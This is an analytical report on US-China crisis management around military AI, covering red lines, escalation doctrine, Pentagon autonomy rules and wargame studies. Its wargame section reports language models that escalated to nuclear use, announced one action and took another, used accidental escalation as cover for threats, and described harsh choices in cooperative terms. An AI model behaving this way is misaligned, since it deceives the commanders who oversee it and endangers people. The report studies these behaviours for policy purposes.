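Taiwan is the red line that Beijing has defended longest and most seriously. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times the issue directly affects strategic stability between the two countries. Yet the two governments still describe Washington's position differently. In September China's foreign ministry said it hoped Washington would "adhere to" its position of opposing Taiwan's independence. Washington says only that it does not support independence, which Trump repeated in Shenzhen. According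 to International Business Times UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*, this stops short of opposing independence and does not endorse Beijing's claim to the island.

Some American officials have tried to reassure Beijing about its political system. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was not seeking to strangle China or change its regime, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that Washington insists on a favourable balance of power in the region. Chinese officials have to take his assurance about American intentions on trust, though they can check his statement about the balance of power by counting American ships.

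### The case for a vague line

Governments often leave red lines vague on purpose. China's 2005 law on Taiwan permits force after "major incidents" that would lead to the island's secession, and Beijing alone decides what is major. The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Its officials hope the doubt will deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. A vague line also lets a government avoid a war it doesn't want without backing down as visibly as Obama did over Syria.

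Vague wording also helps negotiators. Trump and Xi could agree that humans should be involved in major military decisions because neither had to say which weapons he would change. To define "major", each military would have had to discuss what it wants AI to do, and the talks might have produced nothing.

The best-known argument against publishing a red line is that a rival learns how far it can go. Schelling compared this to a child who, told to stay out of the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, without clearly disobeying at any point. In a January 1950 speech, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence line in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. Critics blamed the speech, though historians doubt that it had much influence on the invasion.

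Companies have already worked around published limits on AI chips. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of chips above set limits on computing power and on how fast they could exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon made versions for China with slower links, just inside the rule, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on them. The United States had to rewrite the rule a year later. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also has a published figure, and companies will no doubt plan around it.

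The trouble with the 2022 chip limit was partly where Washington set it. If the limit had been lower, the chips just under it would have mattered less. But the published figure gave Nvidia and its customers a rule they could follow, and it let officials see exactly what had gone wrong and fix it. A vague ban on chips that were "too powerful" would have caused arguments over each sale.

A vague threat can restrain a rival, because a cautious one stays well back from a boundary it cannot see. Some American writers have proposed threatening to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, and they would have to decide how much of that boundary to reveal. But when two governments make a vague promise to limit themselves, each interprets it in its own favour. American officers could say that one order covered a thousand strikes, and Chinese officers could say that a swarm with an off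 switch was under human control. Both would believe they were keeping the Shenzhen understanding, and each could accuse the other of breaking it.

The nuclear promise is clear because a launch order either comes from a person or does not. Other military uses of AI have fewer clear dividing lines, but negotiators could list specific acts, such as an attack on the other side's nuclear command network, that no AI system may begin without a named officer's approval. Such a list would cover much less than "any military decisions", but each side would know what it had promised.

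## How does each military plan to control escalation, and where does AI fit?

A list of acts that no AI system may begin alone would help commanders avoid those acts, but it would be less useful after someone had committed one. Commanders would then fall back on their military's escalation doctrine. American and Chinese strategists both tend to believe they can control a conflict between their countries, but they have different ideas about how, and most of those ideas are older than today's AI.

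### Kahn's ladder

American thinking about escalation still draws on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose *On Escalation* (1965) described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, divided into seven groups by six thresholds. According to a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson, the ladder starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends with "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. A show of force is rung 5, a large conventional war is rung 12, and "barely nuclear war" is rung 15.

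Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking and did not expect every crisis to follow it. In his account, leaders choose at each rung whether to climb. He thought they were most likely to keep climbing if they were losing at the current level or if backing down looked more dangerous than going on (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022).

Thresholds are useful because both sides can see them. During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb Chinese bases in Manchuria, and Chinese aircraft left American bases in Japan alone. The two governments had not agreed to this, but each could see the other holding back. Strategists call this signalling through restraint. Kahn's "central sanctuary" threshold separates attacks on a superpower's own territory from fighting elsewhere.

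This kind of signal is weaker when the restraint is in software. Just Security points out that some American weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, with a person selecting their targets. An American captain might keep his drones in semi-autonomous mode to avoid provoking a Chinese ship, but the drones would look the same to the Chinese crew in either mode.

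Kahn's critics object that his ladder assumes calm and rational leaders. Arms Control Wonk (2009) argues that rational choice might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Kahn himself worried that Americans were reluctant to use moderate force for limited aims and then, once committed, too willing to use "extravagant and uncontrolled force".

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, observed in a 2008 study that American strategists had largely stopped thinking about escalation after the Cold War. China has revived their interest, but they have not reached a consensus. For *Project Atom 2025*, the think tank CSIS asked several American experts to write competing strategies for managing escalation in the Indo-Pacific. The Pentagon's war plans are secret and may be more settled than the public debate.

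### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before units receive them. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described it as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and allow someone to stop them. These requirements reduce the risk of an American weapon starting a fight by accident, but they don't help an American commander judge whether a malfunctioning Chinese weapon's actions were deliberate.

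In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. Gallego feared that a quick revision would shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less room for judgement.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Trump still requires military AI to be "controllable", which he defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. By this definition, an officer who can watch a drone swarm and recall it is in control, even if nobody approved its individual strikes. This standard is close to China's 2018 position at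 the United Nations and much weaker than the broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding.

This kind of control depends on people monitoring the systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Its staff surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

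Hegseth has pushed for speed. A January memo called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", and on 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a plan, with a target of October 2027 for setting it up, and Congress may have to approve its planned budget and purchasing powers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

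The revised directive would also need to cover more than drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Otherwise the Pentagon could regulate a drone strictly but apply looser rules to the software that chose its target.

### War control in Chinese military writing

China has published no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so foreign specialists rely on textbooks and articles by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett, 2016) examines more than two dozen of these writings on conflict short of nuclear war, most published after 2008. The officers seldom say "escalation control" and prefer terms such as "war control" and "crisis management". They describe five stages: crisis, military crisis, armed conflict,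 local war and total war.

Some Chinese writers call the middle stages "quasi-war", in which forces must both try to prevent a war and prepare to win one. Their operations may look like combat even though the countries do not consider themselves at war. The writers do not say exactly where quasi-war becomes war, or how an outsider could tell which purpose an operation served. Some recommend physical strikes before a war to deter the enemy, and others say a limited attack can "clarify the situation" or persuade the other side to back down.

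The PLA also teaches its officers to "seize the initiative" early, by attacking quickly and sometimes pre-emptively. Kaufman and Hartnett worry that this combination could lead an American commander to mistake a limited Chinese action, meant to stay short of war, for the start of a large attack.

AI creates a new way for one side to misread the other's warning, because some PLA writers consider cyber and space operations less escalatory than conventional fighting. Suppose Chinese hackers disable an AI system that American officers in the Pacific use to track ships. The hackers' commander may intend this as a warning that kills nobody. But the Americans would lose track of the Chinese fleet, and the obvious explanation would be that China was preparing to attack.

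The Chinese texts also urge caution. They put political goals above military ones, favor non-military ways out of a crisis, and advise against entering a war before China is ready to win it. Burgess Laird's 2017 review for CNAS found that controlling escalation had become a major subject for Chinese strategists.

"Effective control" goes further than keeping a conflict limited. Freeman and McFarland describe it as shaping a crisis, by escalating if necessary, so that China comes out in a stronger position. Chinese civilian scholars have made similar arguments. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow discuss an article by Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University, who wrote that "crisis escalation is often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict." Another scholar, Zhang Tuosheng, calls the aim "fighting without breaking", which means pressing China's interests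 without starting a war.

Both men cite the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 as a success. China held military exercises and fired missiles that landed about 56 kilometres off Taiwan's two main commercial ports, and Zhang thinks this taught Washington how sensitive the issue was. But the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and many Americans remember the crisis as proof that their own show of force worked. Both governments have reason to escalate again if they think it worked last time.

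Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the US National Defense University, doubts that civilian scholars' opinions reflect those of top officers. Kaufman and Hartnett could not tell whether the principles they found had become operational doctrine, and most of their texts appeared before Xi reorganised the PLA in 2016. More recent evidence comes from the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, an August 2026 manual based largely on more than 15 years of simulations and talks with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. According to the manual, Chinese leaders usually respond in kind, but have sometimes escalated much further to show resolve, especially over territory. They have also tended to use force only when they believed the other side had used it first, though the other side might disagree.

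### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls war shaped by AI "intelligentized" warfare. In its official account, armies first mechanised, then built themselves around networks and data, and are now adding AI. China's 2019 defence white paper placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon". China has since called military intelligentization "a major trend" around the world, in a statement quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

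AI suits a belief already common in Chinese writing on escalation. Kaufman (2023), in *PRC Views On Controlling Escalation In A Conflict*, finds that Chinese writers share a confidence that planners can forecast how a crisis will develop by using quantitative methods that remove human error. She suggests that PLA planners are more averse to uncertainty than to risk. A machine that estimated an opponent's next move would appeal to such planners. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which gives the PLA another reason to want help from a machine.

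An AI model's estimate of whether an American president would back down could be badly wrong. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, so the model would have to learn mostly from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. A precise probability could make people overlook how little evidence was behind it. The idea that the PLA would trust such estimates is an inference, and there is no public evidence that either military lets a model decide whether to escalate.

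### Opportunity, speed and authority

American officials usually approach a crisis as a danger to contain. They have pressed Beijing to adopt measures meant to stop a crisis from escalating, such as hotlines and rules for encounters at sea. Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group traces these measures to Washington's dealings with the Soviet Union. Chinese writers more often see a crisis as something to use. The difference is one of degree, since the American strategist Herman Kahn also thought that nuclear powers bargained by manipulating the risk of war. It could still matter after an AI accident. If an American company's agent damaged a Chinese network, officials in Washington would probably want to explain the mistake and close the matter quickly, while officials in Beijing might see a chance to demand a concession on chips.

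Both militaries value speed in combat, as shown by Washington's push to adopt AI and the PLA's emphasis on the initiative. In a crisis, however, American leaders want a quick call between presidents, while Chinese leaders prefer to settle their position first, as the record of ignored calls suggests. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese leaders begin by asking who is to blame, whether the event could be an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory. These are sensible questions, but an early American call may push a Chinese president into a rigid public position before he has the answers.

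Misreading the PLA is especially dangerous when it acts quickly and the Chinese government replies slowly, because the United States sees the action before it hears an explanation. Americans tend to take the silence as hostile. Chinese leaders also misread the United States, because they treat the movement of American forces as the most credible signal. They may discount a reassuring message that arrives while the US military is moving ships and aircraft into position as a precaution. Faster AI planning tools would let the US military move ships sooner but would not speed up diplomacy.

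The third difference is who may decide. The Quincy Institute expects Xi to make all the key decisions in a serious crisis, after consulting senior party colleagues, advisers and officers. Reports would normally go from front-line forces to one of the PLA's five theatre commands, then to an office of the Central Military Commission and on to the party's foreign affairs commission. Subordinates may delay bad news, although some intelligence can now skip these steps, and leaders probably have live video from the scene.

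The US military gives more people lower in the chain of command the authority to act in real time than China's does, so an American captain can defend his ship without asking the president. This makes local mistakes easier to correct, but also easier to make. Local mistakes can happen in the Chinese system too, since PLA units have sometimes acted without authorisation.

AI could change both systems. An American commander might delegate part of his authority to software, and Xi might use software to rely less on his subordinates for information. Each side would then have to guess how much of the other's decision came from a person. In the June memorandum, Trump sought to keep companies from sharing commanders' authority by telling agencies to ensure that none could disable an AI system the military depended on, or alter it without the government's approval.

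### Questions neither side has answered in public

Neither government appears to have published a doctrine on three questions that an AI crisis could raise. Trump ordered a classified annex to the June memorandum, and the PLA has its own secret guidance, so officers may know more than the public does. But a rival that hasn't seen these rules can't use them to judge where to stop.

Kahn's escalation ladder assumes that each step is a deliberate choice. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship and Beijing blamed a software failure, the United States would have to decide whether to treat the shot as an attack. Accepting the explanation would encourage false claims of malfunction, but rejecting it could start a war over a real one. Under international law, a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, so China would owe at least an explanation and probably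 compensation. Its responsibility for a private company's AI agent would be much less clear.

Some PLA writers recognise that an accident can lead to war, but Kaufman and Hartnett could not tell whether those writers thought China's own actions might be the cause. American policy has a similar gap. In the June memorandum, "AI incident response" covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. It doesn't clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's network without malfunctioning.

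The law of war protects civilian buildings from attack unless they contribute effectively to military action, but the same data centre may process both hospital records and military intelligence. Trump ordered agencies to offer AI companies help securing data centres physically and digitally, including technical support like that given to arms manufacturers. This suggests that Washington regards the buildings as strategic, but Trump did not say how the United States would respond to an attack on one.

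A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would cross Kahn's central sanctuary threshold, because it would be an attack on American territory. A cyberattack that ruined the same machines would be harder to place on his escalation ladder. So would disabling a data centre in Malaysia where a Chinese company rents chips, because it would harm that company on the territory of a country outside the dispute.

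**Spying on an AI laboratory.** Governments generally tolerate spying because they all do it, and when they catch a spy they expel a few diplomats. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered American intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting information about foreign AI. He also told agencies to help American AI companies protect their technology, so Washington plans to do some of the same spying it wants to prevent.

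A break-in at a leading AI laboratory may be more alarming than ordinary espionage. Copying a trained model could transfer a military capability in minutes, whereas someone who steals blueprints still has to build a factory. An intruder who can read a model's files may also be able to alter or delete them, so the victim cannot be sure whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. The Quincy Institute found in simulations that Chinese leaders might not understand how threatening such intrusions look in a crisis, particularly if the hackers leave tools behind for later use. American officials might be no better at judging how their own intrusions look to Beijing.

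### Proposals from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University has produced the most detailed proposals for closing these gaps. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. In the drone case, the faulty software is the initiation, the shot is the action, the damage to the ship is the effect, and whatever the Americans do next is the response. The response can start another cycle, particularly if it also relies on AI.

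Separating the phases lets the two sides agree on some measures even when the cause of an incident is unknown. American and Chinese officers could settle in advance how to respond to a damaged ship without agreeing on how to prevent every software fault. Sisson also asks which dangers to tackle first. The usual ranking by probability and seriousness is unreliable because nobody can estimate the probabilities well, so she suggests either counting the situations in which each type of system could cause a crisis or starting with the systems closest to military use. In a reply, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers to start with systems near deployment while watching newer ones.

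Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, added a list of practical measures. Four of them bear most directly on a crisis.

| Kahl's proposal | How it would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of deliberate and accidental disruption or destruction | Officials could describe an event in the same terms | Whether the owner's account is true |
| Standard procedures for communicating when military AI causes unintended effects | A warning would follow a known form | Whether Beijing's leaders would allow a quick reply |
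| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters | An autonomous shot would be a breach, whatever the excuse | How to check that a human approved |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems | The most dangerous networks would be off limits | Cyberattacks that do not use AI |

Kahl acknowledges that any of this would be hard to verify. Military and civilian networks can run the same AI software, and an observer cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Definitions and procedures are therefore the most promising items on his list, since they remain useful even if neither side can inspect the other. The rule on routine encounters could also help, because it would remove the excuse that the machine had acted alone and so give each navy a reason to keep its weapons under close control.

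Sun, a Chinese scholar, wants crisis channels to carry technical evidence that helps distinguish a failure from an attack, and he proposes logs that record when a system's decisions diverge from what its operators expected. But logs would reveal how weapons work, and the two sides would be least willing to share them when the evidence mattered most. Sun also warns that a human "in the loop" often gives only formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. That warning applies equally to both militaries.

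The proposals cover data centres and laboratories in much less detail, since Sisson's framework concerns military systems. Participants in the dialogue's early rounds discussed off-limits targets for AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post, and negotiators could add certain data centres to such a list. But a government might then move military work into the protected buildings. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests that each side mark out the areas it considers too sensitive for cooperation and stop expanding them. That might make the argument over laboratories more orderly, though Beijing and Washington both say their security requires more protection for AI each year.

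In June, the newsletter AI Safety in China quoted a Chinese expert who supported talks on nuclear command, critical infrastructure and incident reporting, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

Ideas can also take years to move from unofficial (Track II) talks to the two governments. Track II participants have agreed on a version of the Quincy Institute's 13 guidelines for managing a crisis, which include replying promptly and not treating early silence as hostile. The two militaries have discussed many of them in their official working group but had not adopted them as of August.

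## What do wargames show about AI and escalation?

The Quincy Institute drew its crisis guidelines partly from simulations, because the United States and China have never had a serious AI crisis. Other researchers have built wargames about AI itself. In some, people play governments and companies racing to build powerful systems. In others, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the national leaders. Games with human players are evidence of how people reason in a race, while games between models are better evidence of the advice a commander might get from an AI model.

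### An AI race with human players

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team commits to its moves without seeing the others' and may keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three people who ran the game 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024 saw.

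In "quite a few" games (no exact number is given), the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from completing AI at roughly the level of AGI. Many of these attacks were cyber operations, but some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. The trailing side feared that the winner would dominate it permanently, so it felt threatened even when the leader had worked hard to make its AI safe.

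Secrecy made the games less stable. Stealing trained models or research secrets was among the most common moves, and a late theft could change who led the race in a single turn. The facilitators found that building up cyber forces was more destabilising than building up armies, perhaps because teams assembled armies openly and cyber forces in secret.

Few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could indicate how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort had gone into verification, and then ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with large research resources cheated. Talks that started when one side had nearly won mostly failed. The best outcomes came from trust built over years, treaties with strong checks and, often, a promise that the winner would leave the other side's system of government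 alone. Some players paused research before reaching the most advanced AI, but no team delayed releasing a finished system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

The facilitators found the players representing China steadier than those representing the United States, who were preoccupied with elections and sometimes abandoned a predecessor's commitments. Chinese teams took safety at least as seriously as American ones, and the games China won were often those in which players had reduced safety risks most. But in about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. Only one of the 43 games took place in Asia, and most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so the games are better evidence of how such people imagine Chinese leaders than of how Chinese leaders would behave.

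The facilitators designed the game themselves and wrote their account largely from memory, with notes on only 17 games. They built in the assumption that companies race ahead unless governments act. The games therefore can't be used to estimate how often a trailing power would attack. Still, it is significant that players, many of whom worked in AI or were training to do so, repeatedly chose a preventive attack when they could propose any action.

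### Early tests of language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight countries interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each game started with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated early on, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when they would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and that nuclear attacks were rare.

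*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game closer to the subject of the new incident channel, because its players had to respond to an AI failure. National security experts and language models each handled a fictional US crisis with China in 2026. They first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers then told them that the weapon had not performed as intended and asked what to do next. In some versions China wanted to escalate, and in others it wanted to keep things as they were. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted considerably when the scenario changed. The game did not test whether a call to Beijing would have changed the players' decisions.

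### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most alarming recent results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose from a list of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

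At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them. When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but the change suggests that a model that seems cautious in a calm test may not stay cautious in an emergency.

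Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had ordered, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way. In several games, a model whose forces had escalated by accident treated its rival's ignorance as cover for deliberate threats. Officials told over a hotline that an escalation was accidental would worry about this, because a government can exploit even a real accident.

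Some of the violence came from the rules. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model trying to win would lose ground by conceding. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne replies that models given the same material behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. This fairly answers the criticism that the Cold War setting dictated the outcome, but it doesn't show how the models would act under rules that rewarded compromise.

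### A calmer result from the same model

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the countries and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended threatening or using them in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23%.

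GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but, like the other models, almost never recommended using them in Jensen and colleagues' study. Part of the difference comes from the number of turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in a little over a quarter of such games. The rest probably comes from Payne's use of a live opponent, deadlines and rules that rewarded escalation. Jensen and colleagues' result is a better guide to what a model recommends when an officer asks it one question, while Payne's shows what can happen when two models keep responding to each other.

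Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. Asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked twice might therefore get a nuclear threat the first time and diplomacy the second. This should worry the Chinese planners who, according to Kaufman, trust quantitative methods to remove human error from forecasts of a crisis.

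### Comparing the models with people

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-Plus, with groups of students at American universities. The students had played four training exercises, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. A model's choices matched the students' between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second, after the situation had developed.

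Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation alone doesn't distinguish the models from people. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as their actions became harsher, so a commander who read only the explanations could easily miss the escalation. The students made 108 choices in all, and agreeing with them is not evidence of good judgement. Of these experiments, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts.

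### What invented wars leave out

Small changes to a wargame's wording can change its result. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 8.3 percentage points. They also cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Few of these researchers have tested the models in Chinese, the language a PLA officer would use.

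The country a model represents matters even more. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear option in about 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which models were especially aggressive when they played the United States. The two experiments used different models and questions, so neither establishes how AI would advise an American president.

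Neither human players nor language models suffer the consequences of a bad decision in a wargame. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis and that models may lack anything like it. If so, wargames probably exaggerate how readily human leaders would escalate. They may better predict how models would behave, since a model advising a real general would have no more to lose than it did in the game.

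Payne also points out that nobody knows how strong human restraint is. No country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but there have been few such crises, and some may have ended well by luck.

### Games in which the players could talk

A direct test of a crisis channel would run the same crisis with and without the channel. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, came close to this with a much simpler game, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each round a player attacked or waited, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a rival that was waiting and worst by waiting while its rival attacked. Both did better if both waited than if both attacked.

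| Version of the game | Wars in 80 games | Both or several attacked at once | Only one attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no messages | 52 | 27 | 25 |
| Two players who could send messages | 34 | 7 | 27 |
| Three players, no messages | 65 | 51 | 14 |
| Two players told the game would last ten rounds | 80 | 52 | 28 |

The ability to send nonbinding messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. Simultaneous attacks became much rarer, but one-sided attacks did not. Chupilkin takes this as a sign that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes.

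As Chupilkin describes the rules, however, a player could see its rival's message only in the next round, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first round. The fall in wars therefore came almost entirely before any model had read a message. The models may have attacked less because they could communicate, which would be good news for hotlines, or simply because the mention of messages in their instructions prompted more cooperative behaviour. Half of the reduction came from GPT-5 Mini, and Claude Sonnet never attacked in either version.

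The change in the type of attack may also result simply from players attacking less often. If each player's chance of attacking falls from 60% to 30%, and they decide independently, the chance that both attack falls from 36% to 9%, but the chance that exactly one does falls only from 48% to 42%. This roughly matches the pattern in the table without assuming any special effect on mutual fear.

Some of the messages resembled real diplomacy. One GPT-5 player proposed that each side warn the other one round before attacking, much as General Milley had promised to call his Chinese counterpart before an attack. Another GPT-5 player used the channel to announce an immediate attack.

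*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) gave messages a better chance to work by letting each player read the other's sentence before acting. Four small open-weight models played 19,200 ten-round games with simple payoffs. Some games were described as relations between countries, but none involved a crisis. Players switched between their two actions in 18.9% of rounds with messages, compared with 63.8% without, and messages raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points. But most of the improvement came from two models that changed their action in nearly every round without messages. Governments don't behave like that, so a hotline would have much less of this instability to remove.

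No researcher appears to have run the same AI crisis with and without agreed limits, or with and without a hotline between human players. Intelligence Rising included treaties, but the players chose whether to sign them, so games with treaties may have gone better because their players were already more cooperative. Researchers could test a hotline using the crisis in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, by letting only half the teams speak to people playing the Chinese government after the AI weapon fails.

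## Why can suspicion and silence make striking first look sensible?

Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied how two governments can end up at war even when both would rather avoid it. Their models separate the fears that a message can calm from those it can't, but they don't measure how likely a war between the United States and China is.

### The fear of being attacked first

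In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether small fears could multiply like this between two people who reasoned carefully.

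In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes nuclear powers worrying about an enemy "striking us to keep us from striking him to keep him from striking us". In his game, each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, minus 0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has any reason to attack except fear. He then gives each side some chance, known to both, of attacking anyway through madness or mistake.

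Mutual fear either added nothing to the basic risk of war through madness or mistake, or made war certain. When each side had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still did best by waiting. But if one side's chance rose above 50%, the other did better to attack. The first side could work this out, so both attacked at once.

A long crisis makes that limit easier to cross, because small risks add up. A 2% chance each day that the rival will attack by mistake comes to about 45% over 30 days. In a version of Schelling's game with many turns, a side that expected the total risk to exceed its limit would attack on its first turn.

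Governments don't know the basic risk of attack and have to rely on warning systems, which can either miss an attack or raise a false alarm. With a given system, officials can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence, so each side's fear increases the other's, even though each choice is reasonable by itself. Both would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but Schelling saw that neither could verify an agreement to use them, because it would depend on how long officers will wait to be sure. Software that detects cyberattacks involves the same trade-off, and a rival cannot see how sensitive it is.

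### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how two governments that want only to be safe can come to fear each other. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but Germans knew that any navy large enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended.

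Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An AI model that finds software flaws can serve either purpose, since a government can use it to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's. It is harder to judge whether such models help attackers more than defenders, because defenders can run them first.

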